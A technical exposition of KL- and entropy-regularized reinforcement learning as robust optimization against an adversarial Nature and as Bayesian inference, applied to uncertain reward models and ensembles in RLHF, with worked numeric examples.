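Many learning algorithms have no explicit reference policy. They add β H(π) to the expected reward, where H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random it is. Eysenbach and Levine study this method, known as maximum entropy reinforcement learning, and write α for β. With n actions,

H(π) = log n − KL(π||uniform).

Adding entropy is therefore the same as penalizing divergence from a uniform reference policy and adding the constant β log n. The two objectives have the same best policy but correspond to different opponents.

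For the entropy version, the constraint is Σ exp(Δr(a)/β) ≤ 1, with no reference probabilities. Nature's best choice is Δr(a) = β log π(a), which is never positive, so Nature raises every reward that it changes. Eysenbach and Levine give an example with two actions whose rewards are 2 and 1. At β = 1, the worst allowed reward is about 2.31 for each action, more than the agent could get under the original reward. The original reward is not in the set, because Δr = 0 gives a sum of 2, which exceeds the limit of 1. With a uniform reference policy in the constraint, the worst reward for the same policy is about 1.62 for each action.

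Eysenbach and Levine also report, with some surprise, that a higher entropy weight makes the set smaller. Yet in one of their simulations, only the policy with the highest weight handled large disturbances. Brekelmans and colleagues trace the odd results to the missing reference policy and show that including it reverses the relation between β and the size of the set.

Both papers can be right about the same policy because they place different bounds on k, the quantity from the weaker guarantee. The KL set contains the changes for which k is at most zero, and its floor is V*. The entropy set contains the changes for which k is at most −β log n, and its floor is higher by β log n. This difference grows with β, so a higher β leaves only rewards that are better by a larger amount, and the entropy set shrinks. The KL version is more useful because it includes the original reward and allows some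 rewards to fall. But accepting a lower floor always allows a larger set, so the set's size alone does not measure robustness.

The same calculation corrects a detail of Eysenbach and Levine's theorem. They allow Nature a positive budget ε, with log Σ exp(Δr(a)) ≤ ε at β = 1, and state that the worst expected reward equals the entropy-regularized objective. A budget of ε lowers the worst case by exactly ε, so the equality holds only when the budget is zero, as it is in their appendix.

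Eysenbach and Levine tested robustness to changes in the reward by training agents on four simulated control tasks and scoring them on the worst-case reward, r(a,s) − log π(a|s). Agents trained with and without the entropy bonus both did well on the original reward, but only those trained with the bonus did well on the worst-case one. Entropy-regularized training maximizes this same worst-case reward, apart from the weight on the second term, so the experiment confirms that the training works but is weak evidence about reward errors from any other source.

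Eysenbach and Levine's most striking demonstrations involve changes to the environment rather than the reward. An agent trained with the entropy bonus learned many routes for pushing a puck to a goal and often got around a new obstacle, while an agent trained without it almost always hit the obstacle. In a task that required putting a peg into a hole, only the agent with the bonus still succeeded after an adversary moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 centimetres. A separate theorem covers such changes and requires training on a more pessimistic reward based on the logarithm of the original. These results do not show that the agents can cope with a wrong reward. Eysenbach and Levine also acknowledge that their sets differ from the relative-entropy sets of earlier work on robust control, and that their agents may not be robust to those.

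### From a set of rewards to a penalty

Derman and colleagues avoid the problem of an unsuitable set by choosing the set first. The designer lists the changes in reward that the agent should withstand, and the penalty on a policy is the most that any of them could cost it:

penalty(π) = max over Δr in the chosen set of E_π[Δr].

By construction, expected reward minus this penalty is the worst expected reward over the set. In their summary of the method, Brekelmans and colleagues note that it also handles errors about the environment, through a second penalty on the agent's value estimates.

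For example, suppose the designer of the two-action agent wants protection against any pair of errors whose squares add up to at most 0.25. The penalty is then half the square root of Σ π(a)². The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.734, and Nature lowers the rewards by 0.470 and 0.170, which leaves both at about 0.630. Unlike the opponent behind the KL penalty, this one can lower both rewards at once. If the designer instead fears that each reward may be too high by up to c, the penalty is c for every policy, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour.

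According to Brekelmans and colleagues, the set this method associates with the KL penalty gives every action a separate lower limit. In their two-action example at β = 1, this set contains all reward functions that give both actions at least 0.961. The guarantee is then trivial for these rewards, since any policy earns at least 0.961. Their own set is larger and includes cases such as 0.6 for the first action and 1.85 for the second, where the agent reaches that minimum only because it randomizes.

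Eysenbach and Levine give another method that starts from a list of rewards and keeps the entropy bonus. It uses a single training reward r* that satisfies Σ exp((r*(a) − r'(a))/β) ≤ 1 for every reward r' on the list. The entropy-regularized value of r* is then a lower bound on the policy's worst reward over the list, and the method chooses r* and the policy together to maximize this bound. On ten problems with five actions and five reward functions, it reached 0.91 of the best possible worst-case reward, against 0.60 for choosing actions uniformly at random. The method needs the list to construct r*, so adding an entropy bonus to one unexamined reward would not achieve the same result.

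In the two-reading example, the set contains two reward changes: no change, in case reading 1 is right, and a fall of 20 in the bold reward, in case reading 2 is right. These changes can lower the expected reward of an agent that is bold with probability a by at most 20a. Its expected reward under reading 1 is 4 + 6a, so subtracting the penalty leaves 4 − 14a, and the agent is always cautious, as under the maxmin rule. The penalty that protects against reading 2 is therefore 20a. At an even mixture it is 10, whereas a KL penalty with an even reference policy is zero there at every β.

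## The view that KL regularization is Bayesian inference, and what pessimism needs instead

The KL penalty can also be explained without an opponent. The reference policy π0 serves as a prior over actions, the reward supplies evidence about which actions are good, and the best regularized policy is the posterior. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out the general framework, known as control as inference. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies it to language models, which developers often train for high reward with a penalty for diverging from the original model.

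### The reference policy as a prior

Levine introduces a variable O that equals 1 if an action is "optimal" and 0 otherwise. With a penalty weight of β, its probability is

p(O = 1 | a) = exp(r(a)/β).

This is a probability only if no reward is above zero, but subtracting the highest reward from all of them ensures that and leaves the best policy unchanged. Now suppose that O = 1 and apply Bayes' rule with π0 as the prior. The posterior is

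π*(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = E_π0[exp(r/β)].

This is the best regularized policy from the variational formula. With its signs reversed, the proof of that formula also gives the score of any policy π:

E_π[r] − β KL(π||π0) = β log Z − β KL(π||π*).

The posterior therefore scores β log Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory. Any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from the posterior, so training on the regularized objective is a form of variational inference, which searches the distributions a model can represent for the one closest to a posterior.

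In the two-reading example with reading 1 as the reward, an even reference policy and β = 6, subtracting 10 from both rewards leaves 0 for the bold policy and −6 for the cautious one. Their probabilities of being "optimal" are therefore 1 and 0.37. The prior probability that O = 1 is 0.68, and the posterior probability of the bold policy is 0.5/0.68, or 0.73, as before.

Nobody observes O. The agent assumes that O equals 1 and infers what it would have done in that case. The 0.73 is how often the agent acts boldly. It doesn't measure the agent's confidence in reading 1, which the agent assumed was correct.

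In one case the evidence has a concrete meaning. Korbak and colleagues consider a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the posterior is the original model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If that probability is the chance that a reader accepts the text, β = 1/3 corresponds to conditioning on three independent readers all accepting it. Suppose one text has a 90% chance of acceptance and another 60%. The evidence multiplies the odds of the first text over the second by 1.5 at β = 1 and by about 3.4 at β = 1/3. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly treats the reward as a log likelihood, and describes the update under a strong penalty as modest.

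### What the inference account explains

Korbak and colleagues begin with a problem they call distribution collapse. Without a penalty, a language model's best policy is to produce only the text with the highest reward, or the few texts that tie for it. They argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model is supposed to produce a range of texts. The penalty therefore helps define the goal, and there would be a reason to keep it even if nobody doubted the reward.

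They support this by comparing training methods. Maximizing reward without a divergence term leads to repetitive, less fluent text. Generative distributional control, which fits the model to a target distribution by minimizing the divergence in the opposite direction, is not equivalent to reward maximization but performs comparably to KL-regularized training. They conclude that KL regularization succeeds because it matches a distribution. The comparison is good evidence about fluency and diversity, but little evidence about whether the target distribution is sensible when the reward is wrong.

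Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the target from approximating it, and each step can fail separately. An error in the reward makes the target wrong, and better inference cannot fix that. In the two-reading example, exact inference still produces a policy that does badly if reading 2 is right.

The target can also be defined without exponentiating a reward. If a chatbot must never use a certain word, its designer can give every text containing the word a probability of zero and rescale the rest. The designer can then sample from this target without any training, by drawing texts from the original model until one doesn't contain the word. If the original model avoids the word 90% of the time, the filtered model's KL divergence from it is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105.

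Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the Bayesian account. It offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β, and it doesn't yet explain why Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that expected reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The pattern can be partly explained if rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy, with standard deviation σ. The posterior then raises the average reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. But this compares finished policies at different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues saw the pattern during training.

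### Optimism about chance

Levine applies the same inference to whole trajectories when an agent makes several decisions. If each action has a definite result, the posterior is again the best regularized policy. If results depend on chance, assuming that O = 1 also raises the odds of favorable chance events.

Take the gamble from earlier that earns 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, whichever reading is right. At β = 6, exact inference values it at

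6 log(0.8 exp(10/6) + 0.2 exp(−10/6)) ≈ 8.71,

well above its average of 6. Given success, the probability of losing falls from 20% to under 1%. An agent with an even reference policy would therefore choose the gamble over a certain 8 about 53% of the time.

Levine explains that such an agent behaves as though it had some control over its environment, with a penalty for using it, and would use that control to remove bad outcomes. He corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy change. The result is the best approximation to the posterior among distributions with the correct dynamics. The gamble is then worth 6, and the agent chooses it over the certain 8 about 42% of the time.

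The agent's own randomness causes no such trouble because, under the best policy, every action has the same penalized reward, as in the game against Nature. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) proves a related result for deterministic systems, where the entropy-regularized policy remains optimal under a range of attitudes to risk in the penalized return. This kind of risk aversion therefore won't make an agent cautious about its reward if the calculation treats that reward as known.

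### One formula with two signs

The best score in regularized learning and the value in the multiplier rule are both cases of

c log E[exp(X/c)],

with c = β in the first case and c = −θ in the second.

| Penalized choice | Who makes it | Resulting score | Compared with the average under the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π, against π0 | The agent | β log E_π0[exp(r/β)] | At least as high |
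| Weights p, against q | Nature | −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)] | At most as high |

Suppose X is 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. The formula gives 7.30 at c = 20, above the average of 6, and 4.09 at c = −20, below it. The higher value applies when the agent can shift the odds itself, with a penalty of 20 per unit of relative entropy, and the lower one when Nature can shift them under the same penalty.

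Several papers use this formula to cover different kinds of control. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) obtains KL-regularized, risk-sensitive and robust control from one scheme, with separate parameters for actions and observations. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the formula's parameter as distrust of the reference distribution, with its sign showing whether the agent suspects that the reference is too low or too high.

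That interpretation suits beliefs better than actions. An agent departs from π0 because it has found something better to do, which need not involve any distrust. Because the agent chooses its actions, it makes sense to score them by the best result it can reach, net of the KL penalty. But it does not choose which reward is right or how a gamble turns out, so using the positive sign there amounts to wishful thinking.

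This seems to conflict with the reward-perturbation game, in which the same regularized agent faces an opponent. The two accounts compare the regularized score with different averages. In the β = 6 example, the reference policy earns 7 on average, the trained policy earns 8.39, and the regularized score is 7.72. The score is above 7 because the agent chose a better policy and below 8.39 because of the penalty. In the game, the 0.67 gap between the score and the trained policy's average comes from Nature changing the reward, not any probabilities.

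The multiplier rule can also be described as a game in which the payoffs change. Nature bears the penalty in this game, so the imagined player who changes the payoffs works against Nature and helps the agent. For the bold policy at θ = 20, this player lowers the return under reading 1 by 5.9 and raises the return under reading 2 by 14.1. Both returns become 4.09, so Nature is indifferent between the readings. Delétang and colleagues note that changing the sign of the parameter swaps the maximization and minimization in the game in this way.

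### When the reward itself is uncertain

So far, the inference account has assumed a single known reward. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) ask what should replace it when the reward is uncertain. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then trains a language model to score well on it, with a KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues replace the reward model's single score for each response with a distribution of possible scores, and look for one effective reward to use in the same KL-penalized objective.

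One approach is to continue with the inference account and average the likelihood over the possible rewards. If q gives the weights on the candidate rewards, the probability that response a is optimal becomes E_q[exp(r(a)/β)]. Bayes' rule then gives a policy proportional to π0(a) E_q[exp(r(a)/β)], which is the usual form with an effective reward of

β log E_q[exp(r(a)/β)].

Since the exponential function is convex, this effective reward is never below the average reward, so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. At β = 6, the bold policy has an effective reward of 8.71, the same as the gamble.

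The cause is also the same. Supposing that the agent did well changes the weights on the candidate rewards as well as on the responses. With an even reference policy, the overall weight on reading 2 falls from 0.2 to about 0.07, although the agent has learned nothing about which reading is right. Levine's correction for chance outcomes also applies here. If we hold the weights q fixed and change only the policy, the objective becomes E_π[E_q[r]] − β KL(π||π0), and the effective reward is the average, 6.

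Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic version the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model under the exponential likelihood, when robustness is not a concern. The likelihood condition matters because an agent that simply maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty uses the average reward.

Optimism is useful when the agent can find out that it was wrong. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) points out that biasing beliefs towards the best case can encourage exploration. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) presents the K-learning algorithm as a modification of Levine's framework that properly accounts for what the agent has yet to learn. In RLHF, if nobody updates the reward model during training, the policy gets no feedback to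 correct its optimism.

To model a cautious agent, Hahami and colleagues add an adversary called Nature. For each response, Nature chooses a distribution p over the possible rewards to minimize the expected reward plus θ times the relative entropy of p from q. This is the multiplier rule applied to a single response, and it gives an effective reward of −θ log E_q[exp(−r(a)/θ)], which is never above the average reward under q. The table compares the options for the bold policy with β = 6, θ = 6 and an even reference policy.

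| Treatment of the uncertain reward | Effective reward of bold | Probability of acting boldly |
|---|---|---|
| Average the likelihood | 8.71 | 0.69 |
| Hold q fixed | 6 | 0.58 |
| Let Nature change q at a price | −1.14 | 0.30 |

Bayesian inference alone gives the first or second row, depending on what the calculation holds fixed. To get pessimism, the designer has to add an opponent or an equivalent aversion to uncertainty.

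### Combining several reward models

The distribution q often comes from an ensemble, meaning several reward models trained for the same task. In 2024, Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine the models' scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple λ of the variance. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from the pessimistic effective reward, which approaches the average as θ grows and the minimum as θ goes to zero, as the multiplier rule does in general.

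The variance rule follows if the possible rewards have a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Nature's tilt only shifts the mean of a normal distribution, so the earlier calculation for a normal shock applies. Nature lowers the mean by σ²/θ and pays σ²/(2θ), which leaves an effective reward of

μ − σ²/θ + σ²/(2θ) = μ − σ²/(2θ).

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2θ).

For other distributions, the next term in the series is the third central moment divided by 6θ², which lowers the effective reward when the distribution has a long tail of bad outcomes. Hahami and colleagues describe a case like this, in which eight of ten reward models score a suspect response highly and two flag it. If eight models give the bold policy 10 and two give it −10, its reward distribution has the same shape, with a mean of 6 and a variance of 64.

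| θ | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.31 | 5.36 |
| 20 | 4.09 | 4.40 |
| 5 | −2.31 | −0.40 |
| 2 | −6.78 | −10.00 |
| 1 | −8.39 | −26.00 |

At low θ the variance rule gives scores below −10, lower than any of the ten models gives, and Hahami and colleagues object that no distribution over the ensemble could justify such scores. At moderate θ the rule instead scores a response too high when a minority of the models score it very low, which is the kind of response a cautious designer worries about. Including the third moment lowers the score at θ = 20 from 4.40 to 4.08, close to the exact value.

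Hahami and colleagues infer from the variance rule's success in practice that real ensembles are reasonably symmetric and have a single peak. But the chi-squared penalty described earlier gives the same formula for any distribution, provided that no model's score is more than θ above the mean. In this example that means a θ of at least 4. A designer who chooses that penalty for Nature can therefore use the variance rule without assuming a normal distribution.

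Applying the exact formula to a small sample of reward models overestimates the effective reward on average. If each model independently had a 20% chance of flagging the response, none of the five models in an ensemble would flag it about a third of the time, and the response would then score 10 at every θ. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance formula for small ensembles because higher moments are even harder to estimate. But that formula would also give 10 in this case, since five identical scores have no variance. Even for normally distributed scores, the standard error of a variance estimated from five models is about 71% of the true variance.

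Delétang and colleagues estimate the effective reward from a stream of samples. Their rule moves the estimate towards each new sample and, in the cautious version, moves it further when the sample is below the estimate. If the samples are normally distributed, the estimate settles exactly at μ − σ²/(2θ). With uniformly distributed samples, it settled at the wrong values, although stronger caution still produced lower estimates.

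All these rules depend on the reported spread being about right. If the scores vary half as much as they should, the variance penalty is a quarter of its proper size, which has the same effect as making θ four times as large. Hahami and colleagues trace some of this miscalibration to the standard training method, which turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label. They suggest keeping the annotators' degrees of confidence and using a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

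### One weight or two

Hahami and colleagues set θ equal to β "for simplicity", though they say the two weights have distinct roles and need not be equal. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the resulting variance coefficient, 1/(2β), a "principled default" and list not having to tune it as an advantage.

Their derivation supports the first description better than the second. In the optimistic version, β must appear in the effective reward because the likelihood exp(r/β) contains it. In the pessimistic version, Nature's problem has the same kind of solution for every θ and does not involve the policy penalty. The equality carries over from the optimistic version to the pessimistic one because the formulas look alike.

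The tie also means that lowering β makes Nature stronger, because θ falls with it. A designer may lower β to let the policy move further from the reference, perhaps because the reference policy is poor. With β = 1 and θ = 20, the agent in the two-reading example is bold 52% of the time. If θ also falls to 1, the effective reward of the bold policy is −8.39, and the agent is bold about four times in a million, even though its evidence about the two readings is the same.

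The equality assumes a particular way of averaging the likelihoods exp(r(a)/β) under the candidate rewards before multiplying by π0. The effective reward determines which average the agent uses. The optimistic version takes the arithmetic mean of the likelihoods. Using the average reward amounts to taking their geometric mean. With θ = β, the pessimistic version takes their harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. For the bold policy at β = 6, the three means are 4.27, 2.72 and 0.83, compared with 1.95 for the cautious policy. Other values of θ give the power mean with exponent −β/θ.

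Fixing the ratio between the weights does have one merit, which is that the designer has only one weight to rescale when the rewards are rescaled, since both have to scale with them. Hahami and colleagues also mention the more general choice θ = cβ, which allows other ratios, but choosing c is no easier than choosing θ.

### Where the opponent acts

With separate weights, the joint objective for uncertain rewards is

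J(π) = min over p of { E_p[u] + θ KL(p||q) } − β KL(π||π0),

where u(i) = E_π[r_i] is the policy's expected return under candidate i. The agent pays β for moving its policy, and Nature pays θ for moving the weights. At the solution, the policy is proportional to π0(a) exp(E_p[r(a)]/β), and Nature's weights are proportional to q(i) exp(−u(i)/θ). Each depends on the other, so they have to be found together.

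The effective reward of Hahami and colleagues leads to a different objective, because Nature can choose new weights for each response:

J'(π) = E_π[ min over p of { E_p[r(a)] + θ KL(p||q) } ] − β KL(π||π0).

Grau-Moya and colleagues combined the two kinds of penalty in this way in 2016. Their agent was unsure how its environment behaves rather than what its reward is, and Nature chose separately for every state and action. This makes the problem easier to solve, because Nature's best choice does not depend on the policy. They prove that repeatedly updating the value of each state leads to a unique solution.

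The difference between the objectives can be large. Suppose two rewards are equally likely, and that response A earns 10 under the first and 0 under the second, while response B earns 0 and 10. A policy that mixes them evenly has an expected return of 5 under either reward, so Nature gains nothing by changing the weights, and the policy is worth 5 before the policy penalty. If Nature acts on each response and θ = 5, each is worth

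−5 log(0.5 exp(−2) + 0.5) ≈ 2.83,

and so is the mixture. Nature has shifted weight to the second reward for A and to the first for B, and these shifts cannot both describe a single unknown reward.

The per-response value can never be the higher of the two. Let Φ(v) be the minimum over p of E_p[v] + θ KL(p||q), where v lists the returns under each candidate. For a fixed p the expression is a straight-line function of v, and a minimum of such functions is concave. Jensen's inequality then gives

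Φ(E_π[r(a)]) ≥ E_π[Φ(r(a))].

The left side penalizes the whole policy and the right side penalizes each response. The inequality also makes sense in terms of the game, because if Nature chooses separately for each response, it can always repeat the single choice it would have made for the whole policy. The two sides are equal if the policy uses only one response, or if the difference in reward between any two responses it uses is the same under every candidate.

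Suppose a third response, C, earns 4 under both rewards. Without a policy penalty, the per-response agent always chooses C, because it values A and B at only 2.83 each. This violates monotonicity, since an equal mixture of A and B would earn 5 under either reward. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the per-response agent uses C 62% of the time and earns 4.38 on average under either reward, while an agent that penalizes the whole policy uses C 16% of the time and earns 4.84.

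If there is one fixed but unknown reward function, the penalty should therefore apply to the whole policy. Nature's weights then represent a single belief about which candidate is right, and the agent gets credit for responses that do well under different candidates, including responses to different prompts. For example, if two prompts are equally common, a language model can balance its overall return without randomizing by giving one prompt an answer that suits the first reward and the other an answer that suits the second.

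A per-response penalty works better when the reward model makes separate errors on separate responses and the designer does not know how those errors are related. Suppose responses A and B each have an even chance of earning 10 or 0. The next table gives the value of an even mixture of A and B at θ = 5.

| Relation between the two rewards | Penalty on the whole policy | Penalty on each response |
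|---|---|---|
| One is high when the other is low | 5 | 2.83 |
| Independent | 3.80 | 2.83 |
| Always equal | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The per-response calculation uses only the distribution of each response's own reward, so it gives the same answer in every row. By the inequality above, that answer is a lower bound on the whole-policy value, however the errors are related. It is too low if the errors are independent, because they then tend to cancel, and with ten such responses in equal proportions the whole-policy value would be 4.75. But training pushes a policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, so the errors on the responses it favours may well point in the same direction. This is a reason to prefer the lower bound when the errors are specific to each response.

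The per-response penalty is also more convenient, because it needs only one adjusted score for each response, which a developer can pass to an existing training algorithm. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* discusses the same distinction for agents with several objectives, where a curved function can apply to the policy's expected returns or to each action's rewards. Some deterministic policy is always optimal when the function applies to each action's rewards, so the agent has no need to hedge. If it applies to expected returns, individual samples usually give biased estimates of how to improve the policy.

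A developer can approximate the whole-policy penalty by using a batch of responses to estimate the return under each candidate reward, computing Nature's weights from those estimates, and training on the reweighted reward. The batch size affects the objective. For the even mixture of A and B, a batch of one response gives an average score of 2.83, which equals the per-response value. A batch of two contains one A and one B half the time and gives 3.92 on average. The score approaches 5 as the batch grows.

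## What choosing the reference reward commits the agent to

The joint objective for an uncertain reward contains two references, the weights q and the policy π0. The game in which Nature perturbs a reward has a third, the single reward that Nature starts from, and each of the three fixes something different.

| Reference | Penalized departure | What the reference fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights q over candidate rewards | Nature moves the weights | Which candidates Nature can use, and how expensive each one is |
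| A nominal reward | Nature changes the reward itself | The reward that the agent pursues if Nature changes nothing |
| A reference policy π0 | The agent moves its own policy | What the agent does when the reward gives it no reason to do otherwise |

An agent with reference weights treats each candidate reward as exactly specified and doubts only the probabilities, whereas an agent with a nominal reward suspects that this one reward is wrong in ways it cannot list. Hansen and Sargent (2023) separate two doubts about statistical models in the same way, "not knowing a prior" and "not knowing a likelihood". They argue that the axioms of the variational theory express only the first doubt if the states are the parameters of known models, although the second doubt had motivated their multiplier rule in 2001. Similarly, a penalty on moving the weights in the two-reading example does not allow for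 both readings being slightly wrong.

### Candidates with no weight

Because the penalty is infinite outside the support of q, Nature cannot use a candidate with no reference weight at any θ, however low.

A tiny weight can therefore have a very different effect from a weight of zero. At θ = 1 and a reference weight of one in a million on reading 2, the bold policy is worth about 3.81, so the agent prefers the cautious policy, which is worth 4. If the weight is exactly zero, the bold policy is worth 10 at every θ.

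Extra caution about the listed candidate rewards can also make an agent more vulnerable to one missing from the list. Suppose the true reward is a third reading, under which the bold policy earns 5 and the cautious one −50. An agent that knows only readings 1 and 2 chooses the bold policy at θ = 50 and the cautious one at θ = 10, so distrusting its weights more leads it to lose 50. If the designer gives reading 3 a weight of 1%, taken proportionally from the other two, the cautious policy is worth about −7.6 at θ = 10 and the bold one about 1.8, so the agent chooses the bold policy. This correction requires someone to have thought of reading 3 and worked out its payoffs.

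A very flexible prior does not remove the problem. Hansen and Sargent point out that a prior over an infinite-dimensional space of models must give zero probability to a large part of that space. The same is true of any family of priors that Nature can reach from it with a finite penalty.

Wasserstein divergences are one alternative to relative entropy. Their penalty depends on how far probability is moved, so Nature can shift weight to a candidate that had none. But the designer must then specify the distance between any two reward functions, whereas relative entropy requires only the weights.

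### The zero of each candidate

An earlier example added 20 to every payoff under reading 2, which made the payoffs (10, 10) for the bold policy and (4, 24) for the cautious one. The maxmin rule then switched to the bold policy, although the difference in expected reward between the two policies had not changed. At θ = 10, the multiplier agent switches too. It values the bold policy at 1.77 and the cautious one at 4 before the shift, and at 10 and about 5.90 after it.

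The closed form of the multiplier rule shows why. If k(i) is the constant added to candidate i, then

−θ log Σ q(i) exp(−(u(i) + k(i))/θ) = −θ log Σ [ q(i) exp(−k(i)/θ) ] exp(−u(i)/θ).

So adding k to one candidate has the same effect on choices as multiplying its reference weight by exp(−k/θ) and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. At θ = 10, adding 20 to reading 2 is equivalent to cutting its weight from 0.2 to about 0.03. A shift of about 5.3 is enough to make the agent bold.

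How much reading 2 counts therefore depends on both the designer's probability estimate of 0.2 and where each candidate has its zero. The lower θ is, the more a given shift in a zero matters.

One remedy is to normalize the candidates by choosing something that should be worth zero under all of them. The next table shows several such normalizations at θ = 10.

| Worth zero under each reading | Payoffs of bold | Payoffs of cautious | Value of bold | Value of cautious |
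|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | (10, −10) | (4, 4) | 1.77 | 4.00 |
| The cautious policy | (6, −14) | (0, 0) | −2.23 | 0 |
| The bold policy | (0, 0) | (−6, 14) | 0 | −4.10 |
| An even mixture of the two | (3, −7) | (−3, 7) | 0.05 | −1.65 |
| The best available policy | (0, −14) | (−6, 0) | −4.77 | −5.05 |

Subtracting a baseline policy's return makes that policy riskless, because it then earns zero under every candidate reward. Here the agent chooses whichever of the two policies the designer used as the baseline. This normalization assumes that the candidates agree on how good the baseline is and disagree only about improvements on it. That may be reasonable when the baseline is switching the agent off, if doing so is harmless under every candidate. It is a strong assumption when the baseline is copied from past behaviour, because one of the candidates may imply that the behaviour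 was bad.

Subtracting the best policy's return under each candidate from a policy's payoff gives the negative of its regret. This assumes that perfect behaviour would be equally good under every candidate, so the agent cares only about how far it falls short. The zero point is the best available return, so it also depends on which policies are available. Adding the reckless policy from the discussion of the axioms, which earns 30 under reading 1, would raise the best return there from 10 to 30. For the choice between bold and cautious, this has the same effect as dividing the odds on reading 2 by about 7.4.

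### Rewards learned from comparisons

A hand-written reward at least has a zero that somebody chose. Rewards learned from human comparisons usually do not. The standard model for such data, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers answer y1 to answer y2 for prompt x at

exp(r(x, y1)) / [ exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2)) ].

This depends only on the difference r(x, y1) − r(x, y2). Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) note in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the data therefore determine the reward only up to a constant c(x) for each prompt. If readings 1 and 2 were reward models that differed only by such a constant, and the policies were two answers to a new prompt, every row of the table would fit the comparisons equally well.

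The problem does not appear in ordinary KL-regularized training with a single reward model, because the constant multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by exp(c(x)/β), and normalizing the policy cancels this factor. The constants matter when a developer combines several reward models pessimistically. They also affect the variance rule, because a model-specific constant can be correlated with the models' scores for one answer and not for another.

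The type of penalty determines which constants matter. If Nature chooses one set of weights for the whole policy, only each model's average constant over the prompts affects the result. If Nature chooses weights separately for each response, the constant for every prompt matters, and arbitrary shifts in these constants can make the agent trust different models on different prompts.

Chi and colleagues encounter the same difficulty in a training method they credit to Cen and colleagues. When no new comparisons are available, the method selects a reward that fits the data but has a low J*, the best KL-regularized score any policy could reach under that reward. The best-fitting reward acts as a nominal reward, and the penalty on any other reward is how much worse it fits the data. Without a normalization, the method could lower J* indefinitely by subtracting a constant from every reward, which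 would leave the fit unchanged.

Their solution is to consider only rewards whose average is zero under a fixed calibration policy. The average runs over both prompts and answers, so the condition removes each model's average constant but still lets the constant differ between prompts. This is enough for J* and would be enough for a penalty on the whole policy, but a penalty on each response would need a zero average for each prompt.

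The calibration policy also affects which policy the agent learns. After the normalization, the pessimistic term in the training objective reduces to a bonus for giving high probability to the calibration policy's answers. This is the baseline effect from the table, in which the pessimistic agent falls back on the policy that defines the zero. Chi and colleagues treat this as a useful way to build in further preferences about the policy.

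### The units of each candidate

Rescaling one candidate also changes the choice. In the table, every payoff under reading 2 is multiplied by the same factor, and θ stays at 20.

| Factor on reading 2 | Expected reward, bold and cautious | Nature's weight on reading 2 for bold | Multiplier value, bold and cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0 and 3.6 | 0.35 | 5.97 and 3.58 |
| 1 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 0.40 | 4.09 and 4.00 |
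| 2 | 4.0 and 4.8 | 0.53 | −0.57 and 4.74 |

Unlike a shift, a change of units also affects an agent that maximizes expected reward. For that agent, doubling a candidate's scale has the same effect as doubling its weight relative to the others. A multiplier agent responds more strongly, because Nature also puts more weight on reading 2 when the loss under it is larger. No change in the reference weights can reproduce this response for every policy, since the scale multiplies the payoffs inside the exponential.

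The Bradley-Terry model does set a unit for reward, but that unit measures how consistently people choose. If 95% of annotators prefer one answer, the difference in reward is log 19, or about 2.94, and if 75% do, it is about 1.10. Almost all annotators may agree about a spelling mistake but split over a dangerous instruction. A reward model trained on consistent annotators will also have larger reward differences than one trained on inconsistent annotators, and so will influence the worst case more, even if both groups care equally about the outcome.

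A designer could instead rescale each candidate so that its best and worst policies are one unit apart. With the cautious policy at zero, the bold policy then earns (1, −1). This assumes that the same amount is at stake under every candidate, and here it ignores that a mistake lowers the reward by 14 under reading 2 but by only 6 under reading 1. Before the rescaling, the agent chose the bold policy only if θ exceeded about 3.2 times that policy's advantage under reading 1. After the rescaling, θ has to exceed only 0.72 times that advantage.

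### The reference policy as an added reward

A reference policy has no explicit zero or units, but it contributes to the reward all the same. Since KL(π||π0) = E_π[log π] − E_π[log π0], the KL-regularized objective is

E_π[r] − β KL(π||π0) = E_π[r + β log π0] + β H(π),

where H(π) is again the policy's entropy. Choosing π0 and β therefore amounts to adding β log π0(a) to the reward of each action and training with an entropy bonus. If r is zero everywhere, the best policy is π0 itself.

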